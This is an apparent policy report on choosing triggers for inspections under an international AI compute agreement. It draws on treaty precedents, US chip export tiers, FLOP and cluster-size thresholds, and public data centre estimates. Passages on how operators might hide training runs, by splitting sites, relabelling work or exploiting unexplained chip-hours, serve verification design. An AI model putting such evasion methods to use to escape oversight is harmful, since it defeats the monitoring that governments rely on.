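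The host-state problem already exists. Chinese companies train models on advanced chips in data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Until November 2026, American export law restricted shipments of chips to China but did not bar a data centre elsewhere from renting computing power to a Chinese customer, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An inspection clause limited to American and Chinese territory would likewise not cover Chinese companies' training in other countries.

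The drafter can extend the duty to sites that companies from the named states use abroad. The new American rule does something similar for exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that rule depends on where the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. But inspectors have to enter the building, so if it is in Malaysia, Malaysia has to agree, even if the duty defines the site as a Chinese data centre.

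Governments may also want a place on the list, depending on what comes with it. Few will seek a place that brings only inspections, but they may well seek one that also brings a veto, like the one MIRI's November text gives the two council members, or permission to keep larger clusters than anyone else. Under a capability test, a government could then qualify by training the sort of model that the agreement is meant to prevent.

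Emery-Xu and others, cited in Hatz's review, raise a related worry that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global stratification. Boudreaux and others, also in her review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals of today's AI leaders can't be expected to find a similar plan fair. A drafter can reduce what is at stake in being named by putting inspection duties and privileges in separate articles, so that a state can have one without the other.

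### Kyoto and the countries outside the annex

Climate negotiators tried imposing a burden on listed states. The UN climate convention of 1992 listed the industrial countries in Annex I, and the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set emission limits only for countries in that group. Together they were to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*.

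The US Senate had objected before negotiators met in Kyoto. On 25 July 1997 it passed a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, 95 to 0 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary*, 2007). In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the senators opposed signing any agreement that put new limits on Annex I countries unless it also put "new specific scheduled commitments" on developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

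The senators objected that the convention left 129 countries outside the annex, among them China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. They expected those countries to emit more than the members of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, as early as 2015. The list was already out of date when they voted. Mexico had joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, yet both still counted as developing countries under the convention.

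The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, conceding that developing countries had not accepted meaningful commitments, and the Bush administration rejected it in March 2001 (Congressional Research Service (2005)). The list was only one reason for this. The senators also had an economic objection, and some would probably have voted against any costly climate treaty.

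Emissions from countries outside the list grew quickly. China, which had no limit to meet, became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, before the period for the first cuts had begun. Changing the list was slow even when a country volunteered. In 2006 the parties adopted an amendment to give Belarus the target it had asked for, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Leaving was easier, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

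The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to submit a climate plan and report on its progress, with some latitude for poorer countries. It has far wider coverage than Kyoto, but each government chooses its own target, so the shared duty is fairly weak. Universal duties also did not keep the United States in the agreement, which it has left twice.

The comparison is less damaging to an AI agreement than it first looks. Kyoto bound the United States and excused China, but a list of the two frontier states would bind both, so an American senator couldn't complain that the main competitor had escaped. The complaint would return if a third country built large clusters under no limit. The Byrd–Hagel resolution, at least on paper, called only for scheduled commitments from developing countries and did not require them to match the American ones. A modest duty for unlisted states, such as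 keeping a register of chips, might therefore answer a similar objection to an AI list.

### Two named parties with equal duties

The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the best precedent for naming the states that must accept inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases and keep a permanent team at the gates of one missile plant. The START treaty of 1991 added similar inspections for long-range nuclear weapons.

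Naming the states suited these treaties because the two parties owned most of the weapons. Each could also respond directly to cheating or obstruction, so a government that refused inspectors could expect the other to do the same. Satellites could count many of the launchers, so neither party had to rely on inspections alone. A US–China agreement on AI would have the same reciprocity, but the concentration of AI chips in the two countries is less secure because private companies in third countries can buy chips, unlike missiles.

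The INF Treaty also had to provide for inspections in host states that were not parties to it. American missiles were based in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany, and in December 1987 the United States signed a separate agreement with all five, under which they let Soviet inspectors in. The Soviet Union made arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia for its own missiles there. A two-party AI treaty could use similar side agreements, although Malaysia is not a military ally of either frontier state and would probably want something in return.

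The INF Treaty did not limit other countries' missiles, and China built up a large force of the kind that the United States and Russia had given up. When the United States withdrew in 2019, its main stated reason was a Russian missile that it said broke the range limit, but American officials also pointed to China. Naming parties caused a different problem for START, because the Soviet Union broke up less than five months after signing it. A protocol was needed in 1992 to add Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as parties.

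### The American chip tiers of 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created a status list for AI compute, a US export rule that sorted countries into three classes of chip buyer. The rule involved no international inspectors, and placement in the top class was a privilege rather than a burden. It is still the closest thing to a test of how governments react to being ranked by their fitness to hold AI chips.

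The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out the classes. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

- The top class had the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. Companies from these places could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions.
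- The bottom class was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The bureau would presume that it should refuse them.
- Every other country was in the middle, with a national cap on computing capacity for the years 2025 to 2027.

Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) put the cap for each country in the middle tier at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. A country could double its cap by giving the United States suitable security assurances. Companies could apply for approved status, which came with a separate, larger allowance. On the same conversion, one approved company could have had about 320,000 chips in a single middle-tier country by 2027. The bureau set the company allowances at roughly what it thought a developer would need to stay twelve months behind the frontier.

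Governments in the middle tier still objected. Seventeen EU members were in that tier, and members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the single market (European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025)). Two members of the European Commission replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (Virkkunen and Šefčovič, in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, complained that his country had ended up in the "second basket" (translated by Small Wars Journal, 2025). Global Voices' *The AI divide* described the tiers as favouring the Global North at Africa's expense.

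Being given a lower rank seems to have hurt more than the cap on chips did. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, judged the short-term consequences for Poland to be minor. But *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel "bitterly" slighted.

Part of the trouble was that it was unclear what a country had to do to move up. The bureau's two criteria for the top class were measures to prevent the diversion of technology and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared security interests. PISM found the classification unclear and questioned why Israel, Switzerland and many EU members were not in the top class. CEPA's *Trump should support European AI allies* proposed that Washington work out with Poland and the Baltic states which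 security standards would qualify them for it. An AI agreement that names states by vote would lead to the same dispute unless it published criteria that governments could check their own conduct against.

The rule didn't last long enough to show whether states would have qualified for the higher cap. The list of countries with that cap was still empty in July 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025), but by then the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the rule. It announced this on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

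The United States continued to name countries in its export rules, however. In January 2026 it eased licensing for some advanced chips to China, which the tier rule had left in the bottom tier (Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026)). The rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the tier system. Morrison Foerster report that it also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted. All five countries had been in the middle tier.

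This time, being listed carried a stigma. Singapore's government replied that the country was "a trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Experts warned of harm to the region's reputation (CNA, *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, 2026). The United States could list the five without their consent because it was regulating its own exports. A treaty that provided for inspectors in Singapore would need Singapore's signature, and a clause that singled it out as a suspect would give it a reason to refuse.

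## Writing a duty triggered by computing activity

A clause triggered by computing activity names no country, so a government like Singapore's would not have to sign a text that singles it out as a suspect. But the drafter has to decide what to measure. The main options are the FLOP used in one training run, the capacity of one cluster, the total number of chips in a state, and a model's test results.

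California's AI safety law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires a yearly review of that definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A clause in an international agreement needs the same qualities. Outside verification matters most, because a government can't subpoena a company in a rival country.

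### From chips to FLOP

A short formula connects hardware with computation:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

The operations per second are the chip's theoretical maximum, which is 989 trillion for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a real job achieves. It is often around 40 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

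At 40 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. The same calculation gives the other times in the table.

| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 5,000 H100s | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 19 months |
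| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers shortens all these times, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, sixteen chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week instead of 18 days. If a treaty doesn't specify the number format, operators can therefore dispute the limit by a factor of two. California's definition counts both integer and floating-point operations but does not specify their bit length. To estimate the most a site could have computed, an inspector should assume the fastest format and a high utilisation, whatever the operator reports.

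Drafters can also use the formula in reverse to choose a hardware threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 8,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If an agreement is meant to rule out a secret run of that size within a year, inspectors need access to sites with about 8,000 chips or more, and to smaller sites if operators can combine them.

### What each trigger counts

Training FLOP are the trigger closest to what a cap on training forbids. The operator declares the planned total before a run begins, and afterwards reports the chips it used, the dates and the final total. Inspectors check these details against the site's records and re-run samples of the work. But they can enter only after someone declares a run, which a government that intends to cheat won't do.

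Outside estimates are a poor substitute for a declaration. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. If a treaty had capped training computation, a rival government relying on those estimates might have accused Anthropic of breaking a limit it had kept.

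The clause must also define a single run. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, call the result a finished model and start a "new" run from it. California's definition prevents this by adding later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original total. It doesn't mention computation used by another model to write training data. A treaty should say whether that computation counts, because a small model can learn a great deal from a large one's answers (distillation).

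A trigger based on cluster capacity requires the operator to declare where the cluster is, how many chips of each type it has and how they are connected. Inspectors can count the chips and compare the count with the site's power supply before any training begins. But the trigger also covers many sites that never train a model, and it depends on what counts as one cluster. Two halls joined by a fast cable can work as one machine, but an owner who wants to avoid inspection will call them two. A drafter can deal with this by counting as one cluster all chips whose links exceed a set speed, or all chips that one company controls in a region.

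A threshold based on a national total requires a state to declare every advanced chip under its jurisdiction. Much as in nuclear material accounting, the opening stock plus production and imports, minus exports and scrapped chips, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors compare the result with manufacturers' sales records and visit some sites at random. Owners gain nothing by dividing a cluster, but the total is a poor indicator of training. With a threshold of 30,000 H100-equivalents, a country with 50,000 spread across hospitals and universities would have to admit inspectors, while one with 20,000 in a single training cluster would not.

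Companies could add to these national accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. A declaration of how a company uses all its chips leaves less room for unexplained work than a declaration about one run.

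A capability trigger would require inspection when a model reaches a set score, perhaps on tests of hacking or AI research. The developer would declare its results and inspectors would repeat the tests. Scher and Thiergart describe three difficulties. Inspectors must know that they have the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must measure what matters. Protected areas on the chips, which run only code that both sides have approved, could help with the first two, but existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced government. Because this trigger measures the result of training, better algorithms don't undermine it. However, inspectors can test the model only once it exists, and by then somebody may have copied it.

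In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that is available earlier in development. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki suggested that laboratories set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected that loss does not capture the later reinforcement learning stage.

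Loss also has practical drawbacks. Companies calculate it on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to the same article, Anthropic would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. A treaty could use such measures once inspectors have access to a laboratory, but outsiders can't calculate them, so they are a weak basis for the right to enter.

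Cluster capacity seems the best trigger for inspectors' right of entry. An operator knows before installing the chips whether the rule will apply, and an inspector can check this without seeing any code. A FLOP threshold can then define the violation that inspectors look for inside. National totals are still useful for finding missing chips, and capability tests can help identify a model much better than its declared training would explain.

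### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors who have counted the chips still need to know what the chips computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checking that declared work was what the operator said it was and checking for undeclared work, either on known chips or at hidden sites. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every layer in use.

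The chips themselves could provide some of the evidence by recording traces of their work for confidential analysis. This offers the clearest view, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers, and operators might have to replace insecure chips. As another layer, devices on the cables between chips could check whether the data passing through matches the declared job.

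A further layer uses sensors to measure something physical, such as power use, from which analysts estimate how much computing took place. They compare that estimate with the total for the declared jobs, which inspectors have tested by re-running samples. If the declared total is much lower than the estimate, the chips also did undeclared work. Operators could add some versions of the sensors and cable devices to chips they already own.

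Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can distinguish training from other work when a government is trying to disguise the training, though temporary access to the code would help. They are more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

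The remaining layers rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on people willing to talk as well as on visits.

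Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power. The danger is greatest when a monitoring device can also switch chips off, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The treaty text should therefore separate the right to measure computing activity from the right to interrupt it.

The lower the threshold, the more completely inspectors must account for a site's chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million of them, so an operator could hardly hide such a run there. If inspectors can explain only 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 3.6 million are enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they must explain about 99 per cent. Unexplained hours also accumulate, so a run spread over a year could fit within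 a much smaller monthly discrepancy.

Small sites present a different problem because there are far more of them, and each would need its own equipment and visits. Baker and colleagues analyze only rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions don't show that governments could monitor 16-chip clusters in the same way.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, because they find better algorithms and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, compared models' scores across many tests and put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that needs *C* FLOP today will need

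C / gᵗ

after *t* years. At sixfold a year, what took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. At threefold a year, which is closer to older estimates, it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The number of chips needed falls in the same proportion as the FLOP. If 100,000 H100s could train a model in 29 days, then two years later about 2,800 could train an equally capable one in the same time if the FLOP needed fell sixfold a year, or about 11,000 if it fell threefold. A clause limited to sites with more than 20,000 chips would cover the original run but neither of the later ones. The FLOP needed would fall a hundredfold in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, and in a little over four years at the threefold rate.

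These rates may not apply equally to small and large runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help very little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new design makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A developer who must stay under a low threshold may therefore gain less than sixfold a year. This is a reason to treat 2.8 × 10²⁴ as a rough warning rather than a forecast, and it slightly favours a low threshold.

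Falling chip prices create the opposite problem, because more universities and ordinary companies can afford clusters above a fixed hardware threshold, including many that are far from the frontier. The same threshold can then be too high to catch dangerous training while still covering harmless users. Lowering it would catch more dangerous training but also cover more harmless users.

Anthropic's Kaplan said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training computation is no longer an adequate guide to what a model can do.

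Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025. Its later models may well have been bigger, but most of those released in 2026 were still below 10²⁶ FLOP. A drafter who relied on such a forecast in early 2025 might have expected a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to cover nearly every new frontier model by the end of 2026.

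According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Leaving out part of the training therefore apparently doesn't explain why the figure is low. backslashN considered the news bad for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors already watch every cluster large enough to use them. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, smaller and possibly unwatched clusters could use those algorithms too.

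Another participant in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the strongest Claude models had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On this view, the danger depends on how much computation the most harmful capabilities require, which Anthropic's statement doesn't establish.

If a treaty in force throughout 2026 had required inspection only of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have had no right to examine the training of most Claude models released that year. A trigger based on cluster capacity would probably still have let them into the data centres, because Anthropic needs large clusters to serve its many users. But smaller sites could have trained similar models. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5,000 H100s about ten months, or about five if a better algorithm halves the computation.

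A trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP would also have missed two models from other developers that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in late 2025. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

California has proposed rules that depend less on size. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies. The state would also gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, an activity that training FLOP counts do not directly measure.

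### Reinforcement learning, inference and scattered sites

Modern AI training has at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems or programming, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. A clause that counts only pretraining misses much of what developers now do.

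Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are imperfect because the test settings differed. They are consistent, though, with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best scores on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important.

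Kaplan warned, according to Radar Digital, that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. An inspection clause that counts only pretraining FLOP has the same problem. A clause that counts both is easy to write but harder to check, because much of reinforcement learning consists of inference, which means running a model to produce answers. From outside, a data centre generating practice attempts for training looks much like one serving customers.

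It also makes slow connections between chips a less reliable safeguard. Small groups of chips with slow outside links can still send out practice attempts, which are text, so they could probably do part of the work for a training cluster elsewhere. But they would periodically need updated copies of the model, and inspectors could look for those large incoming transfers.

A developer can often get better results from a finished model, without further training, by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies at once. A limit on training FLOP doesn't restrict this kind of inference. A hardware threshold brings the site under inspection, but the drafter still has to decide whether inspectors look only for forbidden training or also for forbidden uses of existing models.

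The H100-equivalent is a less exact measure for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that rates inference hardware by its memory and the links between chips as well as its operations per second. Two clusters with the same arithmetic speed can therefore differ in how many users or AI agents they can serve. If a treaty also limits inference, its conversion table should include a separate rating for it.

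A threshold that applies to each building separately can miss a large run split across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have 100,000 in total, and if the links between them are fast enough, they can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 29 days as a single large site. If slow links halve their efficiency, the run takes about two months. A threshold of 10,000 chips per site would cover none of them. The drafter can count sites together when they work on the same run or belong to the same owner, and require declarations from sites well below the level at which routine visits start.

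Operators can try to avoid a threshold by dividing hardware, relabelling work or leaving chips off the register, but each method tends to leave traces. Inspectors might notice several sites just below the limit with a common owner, or regular heavy traffic between sites that supposedly work independently. Power use may not match the declared workloads, and purchase records may show more chips than the register lists. These signs can justify a question or a visit, but they don't prove a violation, because a company may have ordinary reasons for all of them.

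### Can a number be neutral?

Supporters of an activity-based duty call it neutral because any state can compare its own data centres with the threshold and no state has to accept a label. The duty also applies without an amendment to states that reach the threshold later, if they have joined the agreement.

A threshold also lets drafters concentrate inspections on the largest sites. A university with a few dozen chips needs no special exemption, because the threshold excludes every small cluster. In comments on Californian policy, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defended thresholds because they help keep rules proportionate and narrow, but warned that numerical ones are especially likely to go out of date.

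Negotiators know who would fall above or below a proposed threshold. They can set it just below a rival's largest cluster, or just above a friend's, and the clause will still look neutral. The choice of unit can also favour some countries. A threshold per site favours a country with many medium-sized data centres over one with a few huge ones, while a national total tends to favour small countries. A rule that counts only chips above a certain speed favours a country that makes up for weak chips by using more of them.

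Adding a second condition to a compute threshold can also change who is covered. California applies some of its requirements only to "large frontier developers", which must have both a model above the compute threshold and annual revenue above $500 million. Sparing small companies the cost of compliance may be reasonable, but in an international agreement a revenue test could exclude a military laboratory that sells nothing, however large its training runs.

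Negotiators can make the charge of favouritism easier to test by publishing the calculation behind the threshold. They might choose 8,000 H100-equivalents because that many chips can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and state the utilisation and number format they assumed. Other governments could then dispute those assumptions or ask why 10²⁶ was the right limit. If the published calculation gives 8,000 but the draft says 12,000, and one party's largest site has 11,000, the others have good grounds for suspicion.

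A government that secures a threshold just above the size of its own clusters must still admit inspectors once it expands past that level, unless it can persuade the other parties to raise the threshold. Getting itself left off a list of inspected states would let it expand as much as it likes without admitting inspectors.

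## Counting the states that each threshold reaches

Before negotiators agree on a threshold, they can list the states with a site above it, because public data show roughly where the world's AI chips are and how large many data centres are. Some states will be impossible to classify because outsiders know too little about their data centres.

### From country shares to sites

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which in October 2026 began to estimate where AI chips end up, using customs records and data on Chinese production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's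 future in AI, puts Europe's current share at 5 per cent.

A threshold for clusters applies to sites, so a drafter has to turn these shares into quantities. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in total in September 2026, according to Globaia (2026), which republished the records. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put this at 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents.

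On those figures, countries other than the United States and China have about 5.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 57 sites of 100,000 or 570 sites of 10,000. A threshold of 100,000 therefore can't reach more than about 57 other states, even if the site data are incomplete, and in practice it reaches far fewer because many chips are in smaller clusters. A threshold of 10,000 could in principle reach every state in the world.

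### Sizing a data centre from outside

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images. Its researchers then use the number of cooling units and the size of their fans to estimate how much power the chips can draw, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they convert that power into a number of chips, and infer the type of chip from sales data if the owner hasn't disclosed it.

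The computing power that a megawatt supports depends heavily on the type of chip. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of server and network equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A megawatt of Nvidia's newer B200 chips provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents. A megawatt of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia developed for China to comply with American export controls, provides about 190.

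The table shows one or two large sites in each of seven countries, with sizes from the same database. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Site | Country | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 MW | 325,000 to 570,000, estimated from its power |
| Google Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | 88 MW | 124,000 |
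| Huawei Horinger | China | 242 MW | 117,000 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 72 MW | 84,000 |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | 41 MW | 46,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 MW | 32,000 |

Alibaba's site can draw four times as much power as CoreWeave's in Norway but has less computing capacity, because it probably runs on H20s. The range for the Malaysian site runs from its capacity with H100s to its capacity with B200s. The site would fall below 100,000 only if the owner had filled it with chips as weak as the H20.

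Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. An error of up to that size could put Waltham Cross between 88,000 and 173,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger between 84,000 and 164,000, and Batam between 60,000 and 118,000. All three ranges include 100,000, so a negotiator who proposes that threshold can't be sure from public data whether it covers the British, Chinese or Indonesian site.

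The figures also describe a site's computing capacity, which may be much more than it uses. A site at Lake Mariner in New York State has room for about 72,000 H100-equivalents, and its second building was due to start in March 2026. A drone video taken on 8 May showed no movement in the cooling fans, according to Globaia, so part of the site may have been idle.

A treaty might also define a site differently from Epoch AI, which treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network joins them. Horinger had four working buildings in July 2026, and the largest had about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If the treaty counted buildings separately, each one at Horinger would fall well below 100,000, while Waltham Cross, a single building, would stay above it.

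### Three thresholds compared

The next table applies three thresholds to the known sites and to announced plans. The lowest threshold comes from MIRI's drafts. The last column lists states that may already have a site above the threshold, though public data are too limited to confirm this.

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | States with known sites | States that announced plans would add | Too little data to say |
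|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | All the states named in this table, and probably more than 100 in total | Very few | The smallest and poorest states |
| 10,000 | United States, China, Malaysia, United Kingdom, Indonesia, Norway, Australia, Germany, Switzerland | UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India, France | The five in the previous column, Japan, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Sweden |
| 100,000 | United States, China, United Kingdom, probably Malaysia | UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India, France, Norway | Indonesia, Japan, and the first five in the previous column |

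No public database covers holdings as small as 16 H100-equivalents, so the figure of 100 states is a guess, though probably a cautious one. Nvidia's standard server holds eight chips, and eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so one new server puts a state over the threshold. Universities, banks, telephone companies and ministries all buy these servers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 projects by governments trying to build their own AI capacity. About 109 are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. The count excludes everything that private companies buy for themselves.

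Almost none of these states does any frontier training. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, for instance, opened in 2024 with 1,528 H100s, nearly a hundred times the threshold but about a thousandth the size of Colossus 2. An inspectorate using this threshold would spend most of its effort on sites like Gefion. Inspecting them might still be worthwhile if the aim is to stop many small clusters from joining in one large training run, which is the danger that concerns MIRI.

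At a threshold of 10,000, the list shrinks to nine states with known sites, seven of which are not frontier states. Germany and Switzerland are on it because of public supercomputers that mainly serve scientists. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and Alps, in Switzerland, has nearly 11,000. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so these sites matter more for what they could add to a larger effort than for what they could train alone.

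The count of nine states is a minimum. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which helps with counting countries, but it warns that it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, and a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 15 megawatts. Japan is hard to classify. Its government's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer falls short of 10,000, with 6,128 chips about as fast as the H100, but private Japanese clusters are harder to size. The Nordic countries other than Norway are also hard to classify. For example, Nscale's *AI Infrastructure*, a data-centre company's list of its sites, includes two in Iceland but doesn't give their sizes.

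The threshold of 100,000 comes closest to producing a list of frontier states. It covers the United States and China, but also the United Kingdom, because of one Google building north of London, and probably Malaysia. Most of the routine visits would take place in the United States, because the database has more than twenty American sites above this level.

Raising the threshold further doesn't single out the two frontier states. A threshold of 120,000 H100-equivalents would exclude China's Horinger site and still cover Britain's Waltham Cross. According to Epoch AI, the five largest known sites are all American and range from 769,000 to 1,475,000. A threshold above about 770,000 would therefore cover known sites only in the United States, and would work like a status-based duty on that one state. China has fewer fast chips and more sites that outsiders can't see, so a high threshold per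 site can easily miss it.

### How announced plans change the list

A threshold that covers three or four states today would cover about ten if companies and governments built what they have announced. In 2025 Epoch AI recorded plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that could have 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, nearly two-thirds of the present world total. It also listed about 5 million each in Saudi Arabia and South Korea, 1.3 million in France and 1.1 million in India, planned for 2027 to 2031.

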